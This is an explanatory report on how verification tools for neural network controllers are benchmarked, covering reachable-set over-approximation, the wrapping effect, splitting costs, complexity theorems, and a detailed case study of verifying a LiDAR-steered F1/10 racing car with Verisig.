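# How the verification of neural network controllers is benchmarked, and why harder benchmarks are needed

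## Closed-loop verification and why it gets harder with dimension

A neural network controller is a neural network that reads measurements of a physical system many times a second and sets the next command, such as a motor force or a steering angle. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by imitation of an existing controller, and they test them in simulation. Each simulation covers one run from one starting point. Verification aims to prove by computation that the system meets a requirement from every starting point in a region, including the infinitely many that nobody has simulated.

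Researchers compare verification tools on benchmarks, which are shared test problems that fix the system, the network and the requirement. Most benchmarks are small, with few variables, modest networks and surroundings that hardly resemble a street or a factory floor, so success on them is weak evidence that a tool can handle realistic control tasks. The benchmarks are small largely because errors in the proof can grow with every control decision, and the usual remedy takes exponentially more computation as variables are added.

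### A cart, a pole and the parts of a benchmark instance

A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a short rail. The pole falls over if left alone, so a controller has to move the cart back and forth to keep the pole upright. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, specifies a version with a pole 0.41 metres long.

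The cart and pole together are the plant, the physical system under control. The plant's state at any moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its speed, the pole's angle from upright and the speed at which that angle changes. The state dimension is therefore four. The controller is the neural network, which takes five numbers as input because the angle is given as its sine and cosine. This input is called the observation, and the function that computes it from the state is the observation model. This function is trivial for the cart, but for a robot that steers by laser distances or camera images, it must also describe the surroundings.

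In each control step, a digital controller reads an observation, sets a command and holds that command until the next reading. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each command changes the plant's state, which affects the next command. Sasaki and colleagues give the cart's controller a latency of 0.02 seconds. If that is the length of a control step, ten seconds contain 500 steps.

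One plant, one controller and the remaining items below make up a benchmark instance, a single question that a tool can try to answer.

| Part of the instance | Cart and pole |
|---|---|
| Plant | Equations of motion for position, speed, angle and angular speed |
| Controller | A network whose output sets the cart's acceleration |
| Observation model | Passes on position and both speeds; replaces the angle by its sine and cosine |
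| Initial set | Position and angle within 0.1 of zero, both speeds within 0.05 |
| Specification | From second 8 on, position, angle and angular speed within 0.001 of zero |
| Time horizon | 10 seconds |

The specification is the property the tool must prove, and its difficulty depends on the other entries in the table. The pole's angle may start anywhere within 0.1 of upright and must end within 0.001, so a proof has to show that the set of possible angles shrinks a hundredfold over the first 400 steps. A larger initial set or a longer horizon makes a different instance, even with the same plant and network.

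### Reachable sets and the three possible answers

Write f for the plant, c for the controller and h for the observation model, so that f(x, u) is the state one control step after x if the controller holds the command u. Let R(0) be the initial set. The reachable set after each further step follows from the one before:

R(k+1) = { f(x, c(h(x))) : x in R(k) }

Each step of the recursion takes every state the system could be in now, computes what the network would observe there and which command it would give, moves the plant forward one step, and collects the results into the next reachable set. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) uses the same recursion. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the horizon. If the last set lies inside the goal region, every run reaches the goal. For a plant that moves continuously, the tool must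 also enclose the states between readings, since the pole could leave its permitted range and return before the next reading.

Computing R(k) exactly is infeasible for almost any interesting system. Even when R(0) is a simple box, a nonlinear plant and the network bend and fold it into a complicated shape. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set with a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger. For the network, many tools use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the outputs of each layer in turn.

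An over-approximation can support a proof because it errs in one direction only. If the larger set avoids every unsafe state, so does the true set inside it. A method with this guarantee is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe. It may well fail to prove a safe system safe, and so a tool can return any of three answers:

- Verified: the over-approximation satisfies the specification, and therefore every real run does too.
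- Falsified: the tool has found a trajectory from the initial set that violates the specification.
- Unknown: the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe states, but the tool has no violating trajectory, or it ran out of time or memory.

Sasaki and colleagues describe how CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, falsifies a specification. It first simulates random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sound set-based methods, because an ordinary simulation is inexact and is not a proof by itself. A result of "unknown" leaves open whether the controller is safe, and usually occurs because the over-approximation has grown too large.

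### How small errors build up

Suppose a tool stores the cart's possible states as a box, with one interval per variable. At the start, the position lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the velocity between −0.05 and 0.05. If we ignore the small change in velocity, the position lies between −0.101 and 0.101 after one step of 0.02 seconds. A cart can reach 0.101 only by moving right at 0.05, but the new box also contains a cart at 0.101 moving left. The tool then computes the next step from this impossible state as well as the real ones.

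A rotating square shows where this leads. Suppose each step only turns the set of states by 45 degrees around its centre. A tool that can store only upright squares has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one, whose side is √2, or about 1.41, times as long. The next step turns this larger square, and the tool encloses it again. After 20 steps the computed side is (√2)²⁰ = 1,024 times the original, although the true square never grew. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), a paper on guaranteed solutions of differential equations, works through the same example and gives the general factor for a turn by an angle θ, |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Splitting the 45-degree turn into ten turns of 4.5 degrees, with a new upright square after each, makes the enlargement worse, with a factor of 2.07 instead of 1.41.

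The worst case gets worse with dimension, because re-enclosing a rotated n-dimensional cube in an axis-aligned box can widen it by a factor of up to √n in one step. In four dimensions that factor is 2, so 20 such steps can widen the box by a factor of about a million.

Specialists call this the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) demonstrates it on a stable digital filter, which computes each value as 1.8 times the last value minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small input. In ordinary arithmetic the values settle around 14. When intervals replace the numbers, the computed interval width grows from 0.1 at the first step to about 320,000 at the twentieth. This happens because subtracting an uncertain quantity adds to the uncertainty. The widths therefore follow the filter's rule with plus 0.9 in place of minus 0.9, which makes them diverge.

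A neural network in the loop adds its own error, and bounds on its output become looser as the input set widens. An overly large set of states therefore loosens the bounds on the command, which makes the next set larger still. Everett measured this effect on a plant with two state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. He divided the area of the computed rectangle by that of the smallest upright box around sampled states and subtracted one, so a perfect result has an error of zero. A method that first bounded the network's commands and then propagated those bounds through the plant had an error of 654,556. This method in effect allows both the strongest push left and the strongest push right at every state, which no real controller does. Reach-LP, which matched each command to its state, had an error of 1,590 in about the same computing time.

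Storing the orientation of the square along with its size solves part of the problem, because the square can then turn without growing. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* tested such a method, which goes back to the mathematician Rudolf Lohner. The number of boxes in the final cover stayed at 85 throughout a full revolution, while simple re-boxing needed more and more. The method requires a moderate amount of computation. According to Revol, the work per step grows with the cube of the dimension, so going from four variables to twelve multiplies it by 27.

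Changing the orientation of the enclosing shape does not help when the set of reachable states is curved, however. In another example from the 2026 paper, a straight line of starting points bends into a parabola. Any convex shape that contains both ends of the arc also contains the point midway between them, which the system never reaches. Even exact arithmetic would not remove this excess. Following the curve requires several smaller shapes instead of one.

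### The price of splitting

Splitting means cutting the initial set into pieces and verifying each one separately. On small pieces the network is closer to linear and the reachable sets bend less, so the bounds tighten. The extra computation is well worth it on a plant as small as Everett's two-variable example, where 16 pieces reduced the error of Reach-LP from 1,590 to 34 and raised the computing time from 0.017 to 0.263 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, had an error of 207 after 43 seconds without splitting and 12 after 670 seconds with it.

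Sixteen pieces in two dimensions means dividing each dimension into four. Doing the same takes 256 pieces for the cart and pole, which has four dimensions, and about 16.8 million (4^12) for a plant with twelve. At one second per piece, verification takes 16 seconds for the two-dimensional plant, a little over four minutes for the cart and pole, and 194 days for the twelve-dimensional plant. Parallel hardware shortens the wait, but each additional dimension multiplies the work by four.

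The exponent is the number of dimensions that are uncertain at the start. The competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on includes a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors and twelve state variables. Its initial set fixes the three angles and three rotation rates at zero, so only the three positions and three velocities are uncertain. Splitting each of these six dimensions into four gives 4,096 pieces, which take a little over an hour to check at one second each. The figure of twelve dimensions therefore overstates how hard this instance is to split. Everett points out that splitting works best when the input is small or only a few of its components are uncertain. Tools can also save effort by splitting only the pieces that push the boundary outward, though the worst case is still exponential.

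The required size of the pieces depends on the time horizon. For differential equations without a neural network, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* proves an upper bound of (2w·e^(μH)/ε)^n on the number of pieces, where n is the dimension, w is the width of the initial set, ε is the accuracy wanted at the end, H is the time horizon and μ is a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart. If a longer horizon doubles the separation of neighbouring trajectories, the bound grows by a factor of 2^n, which is 16 for the cart and 4,096 for a plant with twelve uncertain variables.

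### What "high-dimensional" can mean

Authors use "dimension" to mean several things. It can mean the state dimension, which determines how much computation it takes to split and describe sets of states. It can also mean the observation dimension, the number of values the network reads at each step, which is in the thousands even for a small camera image. People also loosely call a network high-dimensional when it has many neurons or layers. The number of control steps, though not a dimension, also affects how hard verification is, because errors can compound at each step.

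These sizes vary independently. Among the competition tasks that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a simple model of a car has four state variables and a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The quadrotor has twelve state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Both tasks run for 50 control steps. The cart has four state variables, like the car, but runs for 500 steps of 0.02 seconds each.

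Progress on one size may not carry over to another, because each adds work to a different part of the tool. Everett notes that bound propagation generally copes well with many inputs, since researchers have run it on image classifiers, but those classifiers were not controlling a plant. CROWN-Reach, one of the competition tools, can handle very large networks because it computes the network bounds on graphics processors, but it follows the plant's motion with a different technique on ordinary processors. Faster network bounds do not speed up that second part. A bound that is good enough for one decision may also be useless over a long run, because an excess of one per cent per step multiplies to a factor of about 145 over 500 steps. This effect depends on the controller. If the closed loop pulls neighbouring trajectories together by two per cent per step, the same excess does no harm.

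Observation dimension is the most misleading of these sizes. An image of a fixed scene may have thousands of pixels, but if the only unknowns are the cart's four state variables, the possible images form a set with at most four dimensions. A tool can then split the state space instead of the pixel space, provided it has an observation model it can analyse. If each pixel also carries independent noise, the uncertainty has thousands of dimensions and splitting is infeasible. Two benchmarks with identical cameras can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. In 2021 Everett still listed high-dimensional plants and realistic camera or laser data among the field's open problems.

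### Three ways to prove something about a controller

The most direct way to verify a closed loop is to follow its reachable sets through time, and the proof covers as many steps as the tool can compute. Most tools work forward from the initial set. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that a tool can also work backward from a target state and collect the paths that lead to it.

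Proving a property of a single network decision takes much less computation. For the cart, a tool might check that whenever the pole leans clearly to the right, the command moves the cart to the right. An off-the-shelf network verifier can check this without a plant model. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and describe it as the most mature class of tools in the area. But they also note that a controller can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because small deviations compound.

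The remaining approach is to use a certificate, a function of the state whose values prove safety or stability if certain inequalities hold everywhere in a region. This avoids step-by-step propagation, so errors don't accumulate over time. But someone has to find the function first, often by training a second neural network, and then a tool has to check it over the whole region. Marzari and colleagues judge that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it. "Verified" can therefore mean three different things in benchmark results, and success at checking a huge network for a single step isn't evidence that a tool can verify 500 steps with a plant.

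### Two complexity results and their limits

Papers often cite two theorems to explain why verification is hard. One concerns networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Deciding whether any permitted input to such a network produces an output in a given set is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given the right hint, but no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer and one output.

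The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. If we fix whether each one is active or inactive, the network becomes linear and the verification question becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But with m ReLU neurons, there are up to 2^m activation patterns to try. The problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a linear program suffices if there are no nonlinear neurons.

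This worst-case theorem implies that a sound tool that always reaches a definite answer must be slow on some networks, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. It does not rule out verifying a particular network of a thousand neurons quickly, because many of those neurons may never switch within the given input set. It also does not apply to tools that sometimes answer "unknown", such as bound propagation, which is fast because it does not guarantee a definite answer.

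The other theorem is that reachability is undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. No algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs, because such systems can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems*, recall that reachability is already undecidable in two dimensions, even for maps that are linear (up to a constant shift) on each of finitely many regions. A linear plant with a ReLU controller moves from one time step to the next by such a map.

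A benchmark instance has a time horizon, however, and Bazille and colleagues prove that the question for these maps becomes decidable when the number of steps is limited. Deciding whether some trajectory reaches a region is then NP-complete, and deciding whether all of them do is coNP-complete. A time limit is not always enough. According to *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012), it makes reachability decidable for one class of hybrid systems with constant bounds on their rates of change, but only if no variable can decrease and no switching condition compares two variables. A sound tool can still verify or falsify individual systems from an undecidable class, but no sound tool is guaranteed to succeed on all of them.

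Twelve state variables are harder than four because of the growth of the enclosures and the exponent in the number of pieces. Both depend on the plant, network and initial set that a benchmark's designer chooses. Neither theorem explains the difference, because the hard cases already exist for one-layer networks and for maps of the plane.

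## The racing car steered by laser range measurements

By 2019 researchers had done little to verify robots that steer by laser distance measurements. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) at the University of Pennsylvania objected that verification methods had only been tested on "low-dimensional systems or systems with constrained environments". They proposed a harder benchmark based on F1/10, a competition for self-driving racing cars one tenth of full size. A neural network steers the car through a hallway, and its only input is a LiDAR scan, which consists of laser distance measurements in many directions. Six months later they published a revised version of the paper (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) with new results for the larger networks.

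### The tests that came before

The complaint about low dimension concerned the network's inputs. In most earlier tests, including the group's own, the network received the plant's state directly, and the state had only a few variables. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a verification tool of that name and tried it on two controllers. One drives an underpowered car out of a valley by first backing up the opposite slope. Its two inputs are the car's position and speed, and it has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The other keeps a quadrotor close to its planned path. Its six inputs are the drone's position and velocity relative to the plan, and it has two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

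Small tests like these can still uncover faults. The valley car had to reach the top with a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The group split this range into 13 pieces, and Verisig verified 12 of them. In the remaining piece, the group found that a car starting at −0.6 scores only 88. The usual test for this task averages the score over 100 random starts, so one weak starting point barely affects the average.

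*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) compared the tool of the same name with Verisig and another tool, Sherlock, on six plants with two to four state variables. Sherlock accepts only ReLU networks, and it verified the ReLU controller of every plant in 3 to 139 seconds. ReachNN accepts more kinds of network because it replaces the network with a polynomial and a bound on the error. The paper acknowledges that the polynomial grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even if each input appears only to the first power, the polynomial can have 2^n terms, which is 16 for four inputs and about two million for 21. A method that does well on all six plants can therefore be unusable on a laser scan. Using radar does not necessarily make a test harder. In the cruise control example in *NNV* (2020), which describes another verification tool, the radar measures only the distance to the car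 ahead and the relative speed.

### What a fixed heading removes

The phrase "constrained environments" is slightly misleading, because the example Ivanov and colleagues give constrains the sensor, a LiDAR whose orientation never changes. They cite *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018), which develops a method for a robot that moves among polygonal obstacles. The robot can travel in any direction but never turns, like a quadrotor flying sideways.

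To see how much this simplifies the problem, take a single ray and a straight wall. Let d be the robot's perpendicular distance from the wall and φ the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. The laser then measures

r = d / cos φ

If the robot never turns, φ is constant for each ray and wall, so the reading is a fixed multiple of d. Since d changes linearly with the robot's position, the reading does too, as long as the ray keeps hitting the same wall.

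Sun and colleagues divide the floor plan into regions so that, from anywhere in a region, each laser ray hits the same wall. They find the region boundaries by drawing a line from each obstacle corner backwards along each laser direction. They assume linear robot dynamics and a ReLU network, so within a region the whole system is linear once the active neurons are known. A solver can then determine whether the robot can pass from one region to another in a single step. Working backwards from the obstacles, the method marks every region from which a collision is possible. Starting points outside the marked regions are safe for all time, a stronger result than safety up to a finite horizon.

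When the heading is fixed, the program can compute this partition quickly even for many lasers. For 298 lasers and obstacles with 12 corners in total, it produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. Analyzing the network took much longer. Finding the possible activation patterns within just one region took almost four minutes for a network with a single hidden layer of 202 neurons, and three and a half hours for one with three hidden layers and 62 neurons in total.

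Once the robot can turn, φ includes its heading and the reading is no longer linear in the state. The region boundaries also rotate with the robot, so no single partition of the floor plan works for every heading.

### The car and the hallway

The racing car turns, but its equations of motion are short. Ivanov and colleagues use a bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. The state consists of the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ. With constant throttle and the group's measured constants, the equations are

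dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633 (2.4 − v)

dθ/dt = v tan(δ) / 0.45

The network controls only the steering angle δ, which can range from −15 to 15 degrees. The speed approaches 2.4 metres per second whatever the network does. The number 0.45 is the distance between the axles in metres.

The network reads a scan and sets the steering ten times a second. At top speed the car travels 24 centimetres between scans. Its tightest turning circle has a radius of about 1.7 metres, so turning through 90 degrees takes at least 1.1 seconds, or 11 control steps.

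Every turn in the track is a 90-degree right turn. The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, or 70 control steps. That is long enough to get round the first turn and roughly to the middle of the next hallway. The specification requires the car never to come within 0.3 metres of a wall. Ivanov offered this problem to other researchers in *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, along with a simulator and trained controllers. The simplest version has 21 laser rays.

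The car has four state variables, as many as the cart and pole, which is ordinary for a benchmark. Most of the additional difficulty comes from the laser scan.

### From the car's state to a scan

A full scan has 1,081 rays a quarter of a degree apart, from 135 degrees right of the car's heading to 135 degrees left. Each reading is the distance to the first wall that the ray hits. If there is no wall within five metres, the reading is five metres.

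The formula depends on which wall the ray hits. In the turn, up to four walls are within reach. Let φ now be the ray's direction relative to the first hallway, calculated as the car's heading plus the ray's fixed angle on the car. Straight ahead is zero, left is positive and right is negative. C_right and C_left are the directions of the turn's inner and outer corners as seen from the car, and each D is the perpendicular distance to a wall.

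| Direction of the ray | Wall it hits | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| φ ≤ C_right | Right wall of the first hallway | D_right / cos(90° + φ) |
| C_right < φ ≤ −90° | Near wall of the next hallway | D_near / cos(180° + φ) |
| −90° < φ ≤ C_left | Wall straight ahead | D_ahead / cos(φ) |
| φ > C_left | Left wall of the first hallway | D_left / cos(90° − φ) |

Each row uses the earlier formula, which divides the distance by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the wall's perpendicular. The division causes problems when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, because the cosine is then close to zero.

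Suppose the car is 0.75 metres from a wall and the tool can bound its heading only to within two degrees. A ray that meets the wall head-on measures 0.7500 metres, and after a two-degree turn it measures 0.7505 metres. A ray at 75 degrees from the perpendicular measures 2.90 metres, and the same turn increases this to 3.33 metres. The uncertainty in that reading is 0.44 metres, almost a thousand times as much as for the head-on ray. Uncertainty about the car's position has a milder effect. If the distance from the wall is uncertain by 5 millimetres, the reading at 75 degrees is uncertain by 19 millimetres.

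Such wide intervals loosen the bounds on the steering command. A tool that treats the readings as separate intervals also allows scans that no car could receive, in which some rays fit a car turned slightly left and others fit a car turned slightly right. This is the same kind of error as in Everett's two-variable example, where the looser method allowed commands that did not match the state.

### One ray and two possible walls

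A set of states can also straddle the boundaries between the table's rows. For example, a car might be in the middle of a hallway 1.5 metres wide, one metre before the inner corner of a right turn into a hallway of the same width. The corner is then 1.25 metres away, about 37 degrees to the right. A ray aimed just short of the corner hits the right wall after 1.25 metres, while one aimed just past it travels 3.13 metres to the far wall of the next hallway. If the tool cannot determine on which side of the corner the ray passes, both readings are possible, but no value between them is.

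A single interval from 1.25 to 3.13 would be sound but very loose. Verisig instead splits the proof into two paths, one where the ray hits the right wall and one where it hits the far wall. The tool has to follow each path through the network, the car's motion and the next scan, where the path may split again. The car is verified only if every path is safe.

The group had already run into this problem with the quadrotor. Its network chose one of eight fixed commands at each step, so Verisig had to follow every possible sequence. In the Verisig paper, Ivanov and colleagues judged the quadrotor harder to verify than the valley car for this reason, not because of its larger state dimension.

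According to Ivanov and colleagues, the complexity of verifying the racing car grows exponentially with the number of rays. If k rays could each hit either of two walls independently, a single scan would have 2^k possible combinations. Most are geometrically impossible because the rays are in a fixed order. When the uncertain direction of one corner sweeps across k neighbouring rays, it can divide them between the two walls in only k + 1 ways. But the branches from different control steps still multiply. If every path splits in two at ten of the 70 steps, there are 1,024 paths by the end.

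Denser scans also make branching more frequent. The group used only rays within 115 degrees of straight ahead because of a sensor hardware problem. If 21 rays cover this range evenly, they are 11.5 degrees apart, and when a corner's direction is uncertain by two degrees, a ray will fall within that uncertainty about one time in six. In a full scan, the same two degrees contain about eight rays, so every visible corner will almost certainly create some ambiguity.

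### How far Verisig got

Verisig converts the network into differential equations so that Flow*, a tool for physical systems, can analyze the network and the car together. The conversion works for smooth neurons such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a neuron with input z, the function g(t) = σ(tz) starts at 1/2 when t = 0 and follows the equation dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g). Solving this equation over one unit of artificial time gives g(1) = σ(z), the neuron's output. A similar equation exists for the tanh neurons in the racing car's networks, but the conversion does not work for ReLU neurons, which have a kink. Flow* encloses the solutions of all the equations, using polynomials with an interval for the remaining error.

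The group trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains a second network to estimate future reward. TD3, a later refinement, trains two such estimators for greater stability. The reward was 10 for every step without a crash, minus 0.05δ² to encourage gentle steering, because smooth controllers are easier to verify. At the full 15 degrees, this penalty is 11.25, which exceeds the reward for avoiding a crash. The group switched the penalty off in turns, where it had led training towards poor solutions.

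To verify a controller, they cut the 20-centimetre starting range into 40 pieces of 0.5 centimetres. If the proof failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. They abandoned a controller if verification on the smallest pieces was still running after ten hours. The times below are means per piece.

| Rays | Neurons per layer | Training | Controllers verified | Width of pieces | Time per piece | Paths per piece |
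|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | DDPG | 2 of 3 | 0.2 and 0.5 cm | 4,126–5,652 s | 1.3–2.0 |
| 21 | 128 | DDPG | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | 16,308–16,758 s | 1.5–2.1 |
| 21 | 64 | TD3 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 4,731–8,641 s | 2.2–2.8 |
| 21 | 128 | TD3 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 13,573–22,994 s | 1.8–3.0 |
| 41 | 64 | TD3 | 1 of 1, except for two pieces | 0.2 cm | 11,915 s | 2.1 |
| 41 | 128 | TD3 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |
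| 61 | 64 | TD3 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |
| 61 | 128 | TD3 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |

Ivanov and colleagues put the limits at 128 neurons per layer and around 40 rays. Verisig did not reach both limits in the same run, since verification of the larger network with 41 rays did not finish. Forty-one rays are less than 4 per cent of a full scan.

For the verified 41-ray controller, the group split the starting range into 100 pieces that took 11,915 seconds each, or about 14 days of computing if run one after another. Flow* uses only one core per piece, but the group could run many pieces at once on its 80-core machine. Two of the pieces were still running after 24 hours and the group stopped them, so 4 millimetres of the 20-centimetre starting range remain unproved. The finished proof that took the most computing was for a 21-ray DDPG controller with 128 neurons per layer. It needed the smaller pieces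 and took about 19 days of computing in total.

Size was a poor predictor of whether a network would pass. All three TD3 networks with 128 neurons per layer passed with the widest pieces, but one DDPG network with 64 neurons per layer failed even with the narrowest. The group attributes this to some controllers' sensitivity to where the car starts. In simulation, cars with hard-to-verify controllers take very different routes from almost the same starting point, and the reachable set must contain all of these routes.

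A controller may still be verifiable even if an earlier verification run did not finish. In the 2019 version, Ivanov and colleagues reported that verification did not finish for any of the three DDPG networks with 128 neurons per layer, and that the tool crashed on one of the TD3 networks of that size. The 2020 table lists two of those three DDPG networks and all three TD3 networks as verified.

### Where the computing time went

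The group reports that the neural network took roughly 10 per cent of the verification time. This is accurate for the networks with 64 neurons per layer, where the share is 8 to 12 per cent with 21 rays and 5 per cent with 41, but for the larger networks it is 17 to 20 per cent. The rest of the time went on the plant, and the 2019 version identifies the observation model as the main difficulty. For every ray at every step, the tool has to enclose a division by a cosine and check which walls the ray might hit.

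So even a tool that analysed the network instantly would have saved at most a fifth of the time. Much research on neural network verification concerns only the network, and progress in such research would hardly have changed the outcome on this benchmark.

The published times also allow a rough check of the claim about exponential growth. For the 64-neuron networks, dividing the mean time by the mean number of paths gives about 2,900 seconds per path with 21 rays and about 5,700 with 41, so the time per path grew about linearly with the number of rays. The number of paths did not rise either, but the 41-ray proof used narrower pieces, for which fewer rays are ambiguous, so the path counts are not quite comparable. Only one controller was verified with 41 rays and none with 61, which is too little data to confirm or refute exponential growth.

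Even if verification time grew only linearly with the number of rays, verifying a full scan of 1,081 rays would take about 41 hours per path. With two paths for each of 100 pieces, the proof would take almost a year on one core, and a full scan would almost certainly produce more than two paths per piece.

### Verified controllers in a real hallway

The proofs concern the model, and the real car may behave differently, a difference robotics researchers call the sim-to-real gap. The group tested for this gap with the 12 controllers that used 21 rays, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the model. Each controller drove ten seven-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway left as it was.

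The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs (91 per cent) with the surfaces covered, but in only 72 of 120 (60 per cent) in the unmodified hallway. Most of the difference came from the DDPG controllers, whose safe runs fell from 54 out of 60 to 22. Safe runs with the TD3 controllers fell from 55 out of 60 to 50.

The group blames faulty LiDAR readings for the crashes. A shiny surface can deflect the laser beam so that it never returns to the sensor, which then registers no obstacle in that direction. A wall 0.75 metres away appears to be at least five metres away. Some faults occurred even with the surfaces covered, and the group shows a scan from that setup in which missing rays led to a crash. The observation model was fairly accurate when no reflection interfered. With the car stationary at a known position, more than 90 per cent of the rays were within 5 centimetres of the prediction.

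Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the real hallway resembles the model. Their results support this only in the sense that verified controllers were usually safe there, and do not show that they were safer than the others. In the covered hallway, the ten verified controllers completed 90 of 100 runs safely, and the two that Verisig could not verify completed 19 of 20. In the unmodified hallway, the verified controllers did better than the other two, with 64 safe runs out of 100 against 8 out of 20, but two controllers are too few for a firm comparison. One verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs there.

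The width of the pieces needed to verify a controller may be more informative than the verification result. In the unmodified hallway, the seven controllers that passed with 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, while the three that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces were safe in 12 of 30. A controller whose output changes sharply with small changes in its inputs is harder to verify and probably also performs worse when readings are bad. However, six of the seven controllers that passed with the wider pieces were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

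The real runs also tested a weaker property than the proofs did. The specification requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls, but the group counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

The group could reproduce the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the turn. They tested four of the controllers this way. Two DDPG controllers, both verified with 0.2-centimetre pieces, were safe in 24 and 51 per cent of the simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75 and 83 per cent. In the unmodified hallway, the same DDPG controllers had 0 and 4 safe runs out of ten, and the TD3 controllers had 9 each. The fault model therefore roughly separates the controllers that did badly in the hallway from those that did well.

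Training a controller to withstand these faults did not work. The group varied the starting positions and added noise to the measurements, both standard ways to prepare a controller for real conditions, but a missing ray changes a reading by metres. They suggest networks with memory, which could use earlier scans to fill the gaps, or convolutional networks, which process neighbouring inputs together.

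Including the faults in the proof would also take a lot of computation. If any five or fewer of the 21 rays could be missing, there would be 27,896 possible fault patterns at every control step, whereas Verisig was following two or three paths over the entire run.

### What the study simplified

The benchmark was harder than its predecessors but is still much simpler than real racing. The observation model covers one hallway shape with right turns and no other cars or obstacles. The modelled car's top speed is 2.4 metres per second, whereas the real car can reach 40 miles per hour, or about 18 metres per second. The bicycle model is reasonably accurate only below 5 metres per second, so a proof at racing speed would need a different model of the car's dynamics as well as a faster verification tool.

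The group also left out the slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Its formula contains an inverse tangent, which most verification tools for such systems did not support. By this formula, the angle depends only on the steering and reaches 7.6 degrees at maximum steering, so the omission matters most in the turn. The group reports that the omission did not significantly change the model's predictions.

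All the networks were fully connected, so every neuron received every output of the previous layer. Convolutional networks are easier to train on large scans, but the tools of the time would have had to unroll each convolutional layer into a fully connected one with many neurons.

The starting set is easier for the tool to handle than its 20 centimetres suggest, because it is divided into pieces along only one coordinate. If the starting heading were also uncertain and needed 100 slices, there would be 10,000 pieces. Verifying them all at the speed of the 41-ray proof would take almost four years on one core.

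Finally, the results come from a single tool built by the same group. Ivanov and colleagues could not encode the LiDAR model in any of the other tools, which had no way to represent an observation that switches between formulas. The limit of about 40 rays therefore applies to Verisig and Flow* in 2020, and a method that handles the walls differently could have a very different limit.

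## Later work on laser-guided and camera-guided controllers

The 2020 racing car study left two problems open. Verisig could handle only a small fraction of the 1,081 rays in a full scan, and verified cars still crashed when shiny surfaces corrupted the readings. Ivanov co-wrote three follow-up papers between 2021 and 2023 that dealt with longer tracks and faulty readings, but all three used 21 rays. Researchers also analysed camera-guided controllers that read thousands of pixels, which was possible because the pixels in their test scenes depend on only a few numbers, such as the position of a cart and the angle of a pole.

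### Tracks of any length

The 2020 proof covered seven seconds of driving and a single right turn. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, extended it to tracks of any length, made up of any sequence of straights, 90-degree turns and sharper 120-degree turns, to the left or right.

The group verified each kind of segment separately. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The tool must prove that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without hitting a wall. Every exit region must also fit inside the entry region of every possible next segment, so that the separate proofs together cover the whole track. Because each proof starts from a fixed entry region, over-approximation errors cannot build up from one segment to the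 next. Straights vary in length, so the group used induction to prove that a car on a straight keeps returning to a fixed range of headings and positions across the hallway.

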